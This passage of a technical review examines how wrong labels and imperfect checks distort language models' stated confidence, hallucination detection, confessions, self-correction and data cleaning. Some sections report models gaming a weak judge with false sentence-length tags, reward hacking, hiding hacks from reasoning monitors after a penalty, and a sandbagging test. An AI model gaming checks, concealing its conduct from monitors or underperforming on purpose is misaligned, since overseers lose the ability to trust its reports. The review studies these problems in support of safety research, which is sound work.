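The effect of a flawed check on stated confidence can at least be worked out for the Brier reward. What follows is a derivation, not a measurement. Suppose the check passes wrong answers at rate a and fails right answers at rate b, regardless of the question. An answer with a true probability p of being right can pass in two ways: it is right and the check accepts it, or it is wrong and the check accepts it anyway. The reward depends only on passing, so the best confidence to state is the probability of a pass:

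best stated confidence = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, an answer with a 60% chance of being right should get a stated confidence of 65%, and an answer with a 10% chance should get 27.5%. The inflation is a − (a + b)p, so it is largest when the model is usually wrong. An answer with no chance of being right still gets 20%. At 80% the two kinds of error cancel, and above that the model becomes slightly underconfident.

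This is the label-noise formula again, with different error rates in the two directions. An ideally trained model would still keep its discrimination as long as a + b is less than 1. A developer who knew both rates could recover the true probability by subtracting a from the stated confidence and dividing by 1 − a − b.

Discrimination gets worse when the check's error rates differ between kinds of question. Suppose the check passes 20% of wrong answers in algebra but 60% in geometry, and fails 5% of right answers in both. The model then states 61% confidence in an algebra answer with a 55% chance of being right, and 63.5% in a geometry answer with a 10% chance. It is slightly more confident in the answer that is much less likely to be right.

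The flaw can also change which answer the model gives, because an answer's average reward is now the square of its probability of passing the check. If a certain phrase makes the check pass 90% of answers, an answer with that phrase earns 0.81 on average, even if it is almost always wrong. An answer without the phrase that has a 60% chance of being right and a 65% chance of passing earns about 0.42. The model would learn to use the phrase under a right-or-wrong reward too, but the Brier reward would also teach it to state 90% confidence in answers that use it.

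If developers then test the model with the same check, they won't detect the problem, because answers with a stated confidence of 65% will pass 65% of the time. Mild versions of this problem are common. Damani and colleagues judged HotpotQA answers by exact string match, which marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. Their ECE of 0.03 therefore measures how well the model's confidence predicts a string match, and that confidence may somewhat underestimate the chance that the answer is true.

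## Teaching a model to check itself when the teaching is flawed

Rewarding a model for right answers usually affects its self-knowledge only as a side effect. Developers can also teach checking directly, by showing the model answers with a verdict on each or by rewarding it for reporting its own failures. The verdict is then the label, and a wrong verdict teaches the model to approve a mistake or doubt a correct answer.

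### Detectors trained on wrong verdicts

A hallucination detector is a model that judges whether an answer contains unsupported claims. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark for these detectors that deliberately includes several sets of wrong labels. Each of its 3,224 examples has a question, some reference documents and an answer that a language model wrote from those documents, and the detector decides whether the documents support the answer. This task is narrower than deciding whether the answer is true, and the detector checks other models' work instead of its own. However, it learns from the same kind of verdict as a model learning to check itself.

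The human annotators found the task hard. Individually they were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two who agreed on a yes-or-no question would have been right about 92% of the time. With the four labels used here, that figure should be even higher, because two mistaken people would often pick different labels. The annotators therefore seem to have shared some mistakes, probably on difficult sentences.

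For the clean labels, the researchers combined several annotators' votes. They then made four flawed sets:

- verdicts from a language model acting as a judge
- clean labels, except where certain annotators had disagreed with them, in which case those annotators' labels replaced them
- clean labels with individual dissenting labels, chosen at random, in place of some of them
- clean labels with random flips

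The errors in the first three sets are systematic because they fall on examples that a judge or annotator got wrong. Chen and colleagues give the error rate as 15% for all four sets, although the language model's verdicts matched the clean labels only 74.9% of the time. The table shows how a Mistral-7B detector performed on clean test labels after training on each set. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were unsupported with the share of unsupported answers that the detector flagged.

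| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Language model's verdicts | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Certain annotators' dissenting labels | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Randomly chosen dissenting labels | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All four flawed sets lowered F1 by two or three points. The paper's introduction says that systematic errors, unlike random ones, significantly harm detection, but its experiments found no significant difference between the two kinds. Accuracy gives the introduction's claim some support, since it fell with all three systematic sets and not with random flips. These differences are small, though, and the detector was weak even with clean labels, so it had little skill to lose. About 35% of the answers are unsupported, so a detector that never flagged anything would be about 65% accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written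 prompt and no training on these labels, reached an F1 of 0.694.

F1 and accuracy also depend on the detector's threshold for flagging an answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether wrong labels damaged the detector's ranking of answers or only shifted its scores.

Wrong labels did more obvious harm when Chen and colleagues used them for testing. A detector that added three worked examples to the judge's prompt scored an F1 of 0.929 against the language model's verdicts but only 0.692 against the clean labels. The verdicts apparently came from the same judge without the examples, so the test mostly measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched with and without them. Random flips instead lowered the same detector's measured accuracy from 73.8% to 65.6%, close to the 66.7% expected if 15% of the labels flipped by chance. With annotators' dissenting labels, the measured accuracy stayed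 closer to 73.8%, at 68.4% and 71.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the annotators' errors fall on hard examples, where the detector is often wrong too, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

### A model's own doubt in place of verdicts

If verdicts are expensive and often wrong, a model's own probabilities might replace them. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested this with six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions, and they recorded the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. That average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86.

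They then fine-tuned each model in two ways. The first version learned to reply "I'm not sure" to the training questions on which the model had been least confident and to repeat the model's own answer to the rest, without being told which answers were right. The second version learned to say "I'm not sure" wherever the model's answer had not matched the answer key. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that both versions answered roughly the same share of 700 new questions. A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the answers.

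| Model | Wrong before training | Wrong, trained on answer key | Wrong, trained on own doubt | Share of questions answered (own doubt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

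The error rates count only the questions that a model answered. For all six models, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped, so the study detected no difference between them, though this doesn't prove that they are equally good. Qwen3 4B answered only about 63 of the 700 questions after training on its own uncertainty, so its error rate of 18.5% could be off by roughly 10 percentage points in either direction. The labels from the answer key were also imperfect, because they were based on matching text. Asaria and colleagues suggest that labels from a judge model would make a stronger comparison.

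Both methods lose many correct answers. When the untrained Llama 3.1 8B answered every question, it got about 56 of every 100 right and 44 wrong. After training on its own uncertainty, it got about 32 right and 6 wrong and left 62 unanswered.

The main limit of training on doubt is that it treats every high-confidence answer as one to keep, so it reinforces the errors the model was least likely to notice. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with confidence too high for the method to flag. That figure must come from a setting where models abstained less, because none of the models in the table answered more than 38% of the questions, and most of their answers were right. A stricter threshold reduces confident wrong answers but also makes the models refuse more questions they could have answered.

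In effect, the method moves information from a model's probabilities into the text it writes, and it can't add information that the probabilities lack. It should therefore help most where training has damaged the model's stated confidence more than its probabilities. Damani and colleagues' model may have been in that position after training with right-or-wrong rewards, since its answer probabilities were much more informative than its stated confidence. Where flawed labels have made a model confident in particular wrong answers, its probabilities would be a poor training signal.

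### Confessions scored by a weak judge

Another approach keeps the outside judge but changes what it rewards. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe a method from OpenAI in which a model completes a task and then writes a separate report, called a "confession". In it, the model lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did each of those things, and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The reward for the original answer stays the same whatever the confession reveals, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

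The judge can be wrong about confessions as well as answers. To test the effect, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both. The tasks required sentences of set lengths, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their true length, and the judge often accepted these labels. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the rules. The confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. In one example, it reported that it had labelled its sentences with the required counts but had not met them.

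Barak and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the model's options. Suppose an honest attempt at a task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more reward on average, so training favours it. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But honesty earns more reward if the judge accepts truthful admissions more often than that, so the judge doesn't have to be hard to fool.

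Confessions are also easier to verify than answers. Suppose a letter has 20 sentences and the judge counts the words in each one correctly 80% of the time. It would count all 20 correctly only about 1% of the time. If the confession is that the first sentence has the wrong number of words, the judge has to count only that sentence, and it will be right 80% of the time.

This argument assumes that the model has some evidence of its failure. In the published example it did, since its reasoning had noted that exact counts were hard and that it would have to approximate. But a model that miscounts without detecting the error will report success, and a judge that can't count may reward that false report. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had broken the rules intentionally. Confessions are therefore better suited to revealing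 misconduct than honest mistakes, which a model trained on flawed labels will often make. If the model represents a false claim as true, its confession will probably repeat the claim.

### How much does the training add?

A model might confess accurately just because someone asks it to. The weak-judge experiment did not include a comparison model that learned the same tricks on the same tasks and was then asked to confess without any confession training. The comparison model's confessions might also have become more accurate, since a false "(12)" after a sentence is easy to notice if you look for it. The experiment shows that a weak judge did not ruin the confessions, but not how much of their accuracy came from confession training.

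Other tests provide better evidence on this point, because the researchers compared confessions before and after training. GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly well when prompted, and training brought a further, smaller improvement. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, its confessions changed little.

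The improvement may have come from the model checking its work more thoroughly or stating its conclusions more clearly, rather than from greater honesty. In the cases the researchers examined, neither the untrained nor the trained model seemed to leave out misconduct on purpose, and the remaining errors came from confusion or ambiguity. More thorough checking or clearer conclusions would help catch mistakes, but neither would show that confessions stay honest when a model has a reason to lie.

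Results on one test got worse after training. The test measured sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, by telling the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not give the threat as its reason.

Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though those tests mostly asked what had influenced an answer rather than what had gone wrong. In a confession, the model also answers a fixed set of questions, so it may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But the judge can grade confessions without correct answers to compare against, so developers can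 train them on ordinary tasks, including those for which reliable labels don't exist.

### A penalty that taught silence

A model's written reasoning can become less informative if training penalizes what it reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The intended label was "this solution cheats", but the penalty also depended on whether the reasoning mentioned cheating, so a model could avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by writing about cheating less.

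Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking (gaming the task's reward instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

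If the 26% rise reflects a similar rise in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The model therefore still mentioned most of its hacks, though apparently in fewer words. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour had become worse.

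This was a small run, separate from any production model. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is stronger evidence that the penalty reduced them in the first run. The quoted results don't include whether hacking also increased in the comparison run, so the penalty may explain the drop in mentions but not the 26% rise in hacking. The results also don't show that the model lost information about its own conduct, only that less of it appeared in the text. Dragan and Popa present the small run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

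OpenAI's weak judge made many mistakes and the confessions improved anyway, whereas Google's penalty made the reasoning less candid. This is probably because the two experiments rewarded honesty differently. In OpenAI's experiment, admitting a hack didn't change the reward for the hack itself, and admitting it earned more than not admitting it. In Google's, a hack earned less if the reasoning mentioned it, so even a perfectly accurate detector of such mentions would have rewarded the model for leaving them out.

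### Mistakes that models correct only in other people's text

Besides verdicts and rewards that indicate whether a model did well, training can include examples of what to do after a mistake. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely includes such examples, because the people who write it want every answer to be correct from beginning to end. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) argues that models therefore learn to continue from their own text as if it contained no errors.

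Tsui tested this by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one condition, the user's message asked for 1 + 1 and also said that the answer was 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and the beginning of the model's own reply said that the answer was 3. The model then continued from there. The benchmark has 286 trivial problems like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with real errors by other language models. The size of the effect is the "blind spot":

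blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's text / accuracy when it is in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally well in both conditions, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own text. The average over 14 models without extended reasoning was 0.645. Because the error was identical in both conditions, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 0.414, and models trained to reason at length had little or none.

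Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training datasets to look for the cause. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data had none, while the typical example had 30 in one large set of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training, so the models evidently could correct these mistakes but didn't start to on their own.

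Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included mistakes and corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76%. Since the blind spot is a ratio, it would also fall if the model merely became worse at correcting users' errors. The published figures rule this out as the whole explanation. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a blind spot of 0.971 means that the original model recovered from at most 2.9% of errors in its own text. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for each set of problems.

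| Problems | Blind spot, before → after | Recovery from errors in own text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 0.829 → 0.088 | at most 17.1% → 61.9% |
| School mathematics | 0.971 → 0.347 | at most 2.9% → 36.3% |
| Other models' real errors | 0.889 → 0.212 | at most 11.1% → 23.2% |

More than 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model had not simply learned more mathematics. It had apparently learned a general habit of rechecking its work. Here, data containing wrong statements improved self-correction, and insisting on flawless examples may have caused the original problem.

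But the inserted errors were not the model's own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. These are mistakes a model could recognize but had left uncorrected in its own answer. It may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore describes how models treat errors they could correct, and is weak evidence of how many of their everyday mistakes they could catch.

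### Why inserted mistakes teach less than real ones

If examples of correction help, developers could easily produce them by inserting mistakes into correct solutions. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the training loss so that the model would learn to recognize and fix the errors without learning to produce them.

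The training improved accuracy only slightly. On multiplication, the models scored less than five points higher than models trained on the same kind of solutions without errors. On Sudoku, two of the three models improved by about ten points and the third did not improve.

The reason became clearer when the researchers gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were artificial, made by the program that had produced the training errors, and others were natural, made by a model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognized 83% of the artificial errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, recognizing 100% of the artificial errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected only 40% of the natural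 ones. When it failed to correct one, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues checked whether the artificial errors were realistic. They took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each solution. In 95–99% of cases, at least one artificial error matched the natural one exactly. They didn't report the same check for Sudoku, so less realistic errors may partly explain the larger fall there.

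Even an inserted error identical to a natural one can appear in the wrong place, though. For example, 9,872 + 86,380 is 96,252. If a program inserts 106,252 into a solution where the model would have added correctly, the text differs from the model's own calculation, and the model can learn to treat that difference as a sign of a mistake. But when the model carries a digit wrongly and writes 106,252 itself, the text matches its calculation, so that sign is missing. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to this kind of mismatch, in which natural errors depend on the context in ways that inserted ones do not. The explanation also fits the repeated mistakes, since the model still seemed to assign the wrong step the highest probability.

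Recognition of natural errors collapsed even in Sudoku, where a move is much easier to check than to find. Checking a move only requires comparing it with the row, column and box.

These results make Tsui's 76% reduction harder to interpret. Tsui's training data was more natural, because the mistakes in it arose while reasoning models were solving problems, but they were still not Llama's own mistakes. The errors in the test weren't Llama's own either, and Wu and colleagues' models also did well on that kind of test. Tsui's main results don't include how many natural mistakes of its own the fine-tuned Llama could catch, which would show how far the learned habit extends.

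Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches self-correction better because the model practises on its own mistakes. This is consistent with reasoning models having small blind spots. It also means that reinforcement learning can help a model correct errors while it reasons but still leave it overconfident in its final answer, since rewards based only on whether an answer is right often cause overconfidence.

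The same difficulty could affect diffusion language models, which generate a whole passage over several steps instead of from left to right. Standard training hides some tokens and leaves the rest correct, so the model doesn't learn to detect wrong ones. Corrupted-token training replaces some visible tokens with wrong ones and teaches the model to find and correct them. Randomly chosen wrong tokens are easy to produce but tend to look out of place. Wu and colleagues' reasoning implies that a model should learn more from corruptions drawn from its own earlier predictions.

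### Wrong answers followed by an admission

Li and colleagues used wrong answers for a different purpose, to train GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors. In half of the training conversations, the model's first reply was deliberately false. Next came a follow-up question about that reply, and the training answer was always an honest report. They wanted this honesty to carry over to other situations, including ones where the model was pursuing a hidden objective.

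Training on the honest reports had almost no effect on later tests unless it also taught the model to give false first replies. GPT-4.1 already reported honestly on false answers before this training, even when the researchers had written the wrong answer for it, so the honest reports alone taught it nothing new. The full training therefore seems to have changed how willing the model was to admit errors it could already recognize. The experiment did not test whether the model could learn to detect errors it had previously missed.

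## Whether cleaning the data improves self-knowledge

If wrong labels distort a model's confidence, the obvious remedy is to remove or correct them. The effect depends on which labels developers clean. Training labels shape the model itself. After training, developers often use a smaller set of held-back labels to adjust the model's confidence. They then use test labels to measure how reliable that confidence is, so cleaning the test labels changes the measurement but not the model.

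### How automatic cleaning works

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, so cleaning usually starts with a model that flags suspicious ones. The best-known method, confident learning, flags a label when the model is confident in a different one. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the model's average confidence in that class over all the examples labelled with it. Suppose the average is 0.80 for "cat" and 0.60 for "dog". If a photograph labelled "dog" gets 0.85 for "cat", the method flags the label. If the photograph instead gets 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", neither class reaches its threshold and the label stays.

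A model that has memorized a wrong label will predict that label, so the usual solution is to split the data into several parts and check the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tried a simpler approach, ranking training examples by the model's own loss on them. It did badly at finding labels they had flipped, possibly because the model had memorized them.

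Hao and colleagues' method uses two models and flags a label only if both predict another class with high confidence. They compared it with confident learning on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both methods flagged more than 1,200 of the same images. Hao and colleagues' method flagged another 994, and human checkers judged about 66.5% of those to be real errors. Confident learning flagged another 82, of which the checkers judged 54% to be real errors. The flags became less reliable as the models' confidence fell. The checkers saw the models' predictions next to each label and could consult a chatbot, so their verdicts were not independent of model output.

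On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Hao and colleagues used two language models to flag label errors and GPT-4o to check the flags. If all three models share a misconception, this procedure counts a correct label as a confirmed error.

### Errors that the judge shares

This kind of cleaning is circular because it uses a model's confidence to find the errors that may have distorted that confidence. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) argues that a network's ordinary output probabilities do not reflect its uncertainty, and uses other uncertainty estimates instead.

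Calibrating the detector first solves part of the problem. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, point out that classifiers tend to be underconfident about rare classes, so a detector will flag many correct labels in those classes. In a collection of text messages that were 90% legitimate, the five labels with the lowest trust scores from an uncalibrated detector were all "spam", and three of them were correct. Discarding all five would have made spam even rarer in the data. After calibration, the labels with the lowest scores included phone advertisements wrongly marked as legitimate.

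The researchers tested four detectors of label errors on 19 datasets whose labels came from simple rules, such as treating any film review that contains "pleasant" as positive. Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. For each detector, they removed the least trusted examples, trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured its average log loss on the test labels. Calibrating before removing examples significantly lowered the loss for all four detectors. A few dozen held-back labels were enough for calibration to help. Calibrating on labels with the same kinds of errors as the training data helped less, but did no significant harm.

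Log loss combines accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show which improved. The researchers also used clean labels to decide how many examples to remove, and many developers have no clean labels.

Calibration can't expose a mistake that the model checking the labels has learned. A model trained on some long-haired cats mislabelled "lynx" will confidently predict "lynx" for the others and flag none of them. Using a second model helps only if it hasn't learned the same mistake. Khan and Misri acknowledge this limit in their screening, which compared two passes of the same language model and so kept any error that both passes made.

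Agreement between reward models can add very little when they favor similar responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) examined preference labels that reward models would reverse. The reversals proposed by two strong reward models matched human preferences 57% and 61% of the time, and combining the models gave 60%, where chance would be 50%. Reward models that share a bias towards confident wording could also agree on reversing correct labels.

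### Cleaning a classifier's training labels

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis on medical images, shows what perfect cleaning could achieve. Its networks were trained on labels with different rates of random error, using a method that tolerates such errors, and tested on clean labels. The table compares training with no wrong labels to training with 20% wrong labels. The last column gives the ECE after an adjustment fitted on clean held-out labels.

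| Images | Accuracy: 0% wrong → 20% wrong | ECE, unadjusted | ECE, adjusted on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, balanced classes | 44.4% → 43.0% | 0.262 → 0.214 | 0.026 → 0.033 |
| Chest X-rays, all | 65.1% → 64.7% | 0.211 → 0.162 | 0.059 → 0.050 |
| Skin lesions | 90.9% → 89.8% | 0.018 → 0.035 | 0.012 → 0.009 |
| Colon tissue | 85.3% → 84.5% | 0.045 → 0.034 | 0.016 → 0.020 |

On three of the four collections, the unadjusted ECE was worse with clean training labels. Networks are usually overconfident, and random label errors partly offset this by lowering their confidence, so removing the errors exposes the overconfidence. In Khan and Misri's experiment, however, ECE was nearly the same with clean labels as with 10% random errors, although one model was overconfident and the other underconfident.

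ECE can miss a change for another reason. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* constructs an extremely miscalibrated set of predictions with an ECE of only 0.003, because overconfident and underconfident answers fall into the same group and cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a group have 91% confidence and are always right, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, even though the less confident answers are right more often. If cleaning the data reversed that order, ECE would not show the improvement.

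The last column suggests that clean adjustment labels matter much more for calibration than clean training labels. After adjustment, ECE was about the same whether or not a fifth of the training labels were wrong. That may not hold for networks that have memorized their labels, or for systematic label errors, which can lead a model to give a right answer and a wrong one the same confidence. The figures also don't measure discrimination, which a simple adjustment can do little to restore.

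Adebayo and colleagues tested whether changing training labels could improve calibration. They flipped 20% of the training labels for a simple linear classifier, then estimated how much changing each label would affect calibration error on a set of test examples. They reversed the 20% of labels they estimated were most harmful and trained for one more pass. Calibration improved in every demographic group, and most in the smallest. This is direct evidence that relabelling can help, but the method needs correctly labelled examples to begin with, and it chooses labels for their effect on calibration. A method that looks only for wrong labels might help less.

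The smallest groups also had the most to gain from correcting labels, because flipping even 5% of training labels could noticeably change the model's calibration for them. Training methods that tolerate label errors did not solve this. In a test on altered photographs, they kept calibration stable for the majority group when fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority group remained sensitive at low error rates. Calibration averaged over all users might therefore not show the harm from wrong labels or the benefit of correcting them.

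Cleaning the data sometimes seems not to help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors to look for wrong labels among 870,514 apps, each marked as removed from Google's store or still available. Dropping the flagged apps from the training data never improved the classifier, whose AUROC for predicting removal was 0.791 before cleaning and between 0.768 and 0.790 afterwards. Reversing the labels that all three detectors had flagged didn't help either.

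One possible reason is that many flagged apps were unusual but correctly labelled. Another is that the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. If both contain the same errors, a model that stops making those errors will get a worse score. A classifier trained only on the apps that all three detectors flagged had an AUROC of about 0.25, so it had learned the reverse of the usual pattern. This does not settle whether the flagged labels were wrong, because two of the detectors select apps because their labels contradict the usual pattern, and correct labels can do that too.

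### Language models, checkers and reward models

Few controlled studies, if any, seem to compare a language model's calibration or discrimination before and after cleaning its training labels. The closest test is in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), which trained models to state calibrated confidence. The researchers had deliberately added a little random noise to the target confidence values. Leaving it out made no measurable difference, with an AUROC of 0.77 instead of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.05 instead of 0.04. Small random errors in a number are easy to average out, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of labels that wrongly mark answers as correct or incorrect.

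The evidence is better for models that check reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained checkers to judge each step of a mathematical solution. A common way to label a step automatically is to have a model continue from it eight times and call the step correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. This method labels a bad step correct whenever a continuation recovers from it. Zhang and colleagues compared these labels with a language model's judgments and with human ones.

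| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Error-finding score (F1) | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model's judgments | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score combines how often the checker finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution with how often it accepts a correct one. Human labels produced by far the best error-finding with the least data, although the human-labeled examples also covered different problems. The final-answer results in the last column barely differ, and the three sources rank in the opposite order. A developer who looked only at those results would have concluded that better labels made no difference to the checker.

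Zhang and colleagues then cleaned the automatic labels by keeping only the solutions for which the continuations and the language model agreed on the location of the first error, which left about 40% of them. The checker trained on these found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgments. Discarding more than half the data therefore did little harm, but the result doesn't show that agreement produces better labels than the language model alone, since the language model had also given every label that was kept. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that a checker trained on automatically generated labels was very poor at finding errors on the same benchmark.

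Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, cleaned the training data for classifiers that judge whether one text is factually consistent with another. They used an ensemble of language models to flag labels that it confidently disagreed with. Reversing these labels or removing the examples improved the classifiers' AUROC by up to 4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen examples did not help. This AUROC measures how well a classifier separates consistent texts from inconsistent ones, so the improvement does not show that a classifier's confidence became better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The ensemble also helped produce the corrected test labels, so any mistakes it shared with the original annotators remained in both the training and test labels.

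*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compares ordinary training of reward models on flipped preference labels with methods that correct for the flips. On a dataset of safety judgments, one correction lowered the average squared error against clean labels from 0.089 to 0.073, but lowered the average absolute error much further, from 0.273 to 0.100. The correction seems to have replaced many moderate errors, of the kind that shrunken probabilities produce, with fewer and larger ones. If every prediction were off by 0.27, the squared error would be about 0.07, which is not far from the uncorrected model's result. If a tenth of the predictions were completely wrong and the rest perfect, both errors would be 0.10, which is closer to the corrected model's results. The other two datasets show the same pattern. A reward model could therefore become more accurate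 and still be more confident in its remaining mistakes.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) trains language models on cleaned preferences. Discarding 20–30% of the pairs worked best with methods that let the researchers choose how much to remove. The paper measured how often the models' answers won or tied in comparisons and how highly a reward model scored them. Both measures could improve while a model's confidence became less reliable.

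### Wrong labels in the adjustment set

Temperature scaling, the most common adjustment, fits a single number, the temperature, after training. Developers compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on held-back labels, and if it is overconfident, they raise the temperature until the two match as closely as possible. Wrong labels distort this comparison because they make the model look less accurate than it is. For random errors, substituting the true accuracy of a group of answers for p in the label-noise formula for classifiers gives their apparent accuracy. With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, answers that are right 90% of the time appear to be right 72% of the time. A model that is 90% confident in those answers is perfectly calibrated on them, but it appears overconfident, so temperature scaling lowers its confidence towards 72%.

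The thesis found this effect on all its image collections. In one experiment, a network trained on clean skin-lesion labels had an ECE of 0.017 before temperature scaling and 0.165 after temperature scaling with 20% wrong labels. The next table gives ECE for the more realistic case where 20% of the labels were wrong in both training and temperature scaling.

| Images | No adjustment | Temperature scaling on wrong labels | Corrected scaling, known error rates | Corrected scaling, estimated error rates |
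|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, balanced classes | 0.214 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| Chest X-rays, all | 0.162 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Skin lesions | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Colon tissue | 0.034 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Ordinary temperature scaling ended at an ECE of 0.10 to 0.13 on every collection, so it improved calibration for the networks that started out badly calibrated and worsened it for the others. This roughly matches the formula, which gives a difference of 8 to 18 points between true and apparent accuracy at these networks' accuracies.

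The thesis concludes that calibration methods are more sensitive to label errors than training is. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points in these experiments but left large calibration errors after temperature scaling. The comparison is a little unfair, because the training method had protection against wrong labels and ordinary temperature scaling had none.

The proposed remedy inverts the formula to estimate each group's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy, then fits the temperature to that estimate. This requires knowing how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. Feng and colleagues showed that even an exact correction fails during long training because the network memorizes its labels. A single temperature cannot memorize them, so the same idea works much better here.

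The remedy depends on a good estimate of the error rates. On the full X-ray collection, where most images show no disease, the estimates were unreliable. With 5% wrong labels, the corrected method gave an ECE of 0.129, worse than the 0.057 for ordinary temperature scaling. A more general version allows error rates to differ between classes, but it still assumes that errors depend only on the true class, so it would not handle annotators who mislabel only long-haired cats.

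Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCal*, give less weight to adjustment labels that contradict the model, which avoids the need to estimate error rates. They tested this mainly on random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, with wrong labels in both the training and adjustment sets. Average ECE was 0.188 without adjustment, 0.147 after standard adjustment on the wrong labels, and 0.113 with their weights. Standard adjustment on clean labels reached 0.057, even though the forests had still learned from wrong labels.

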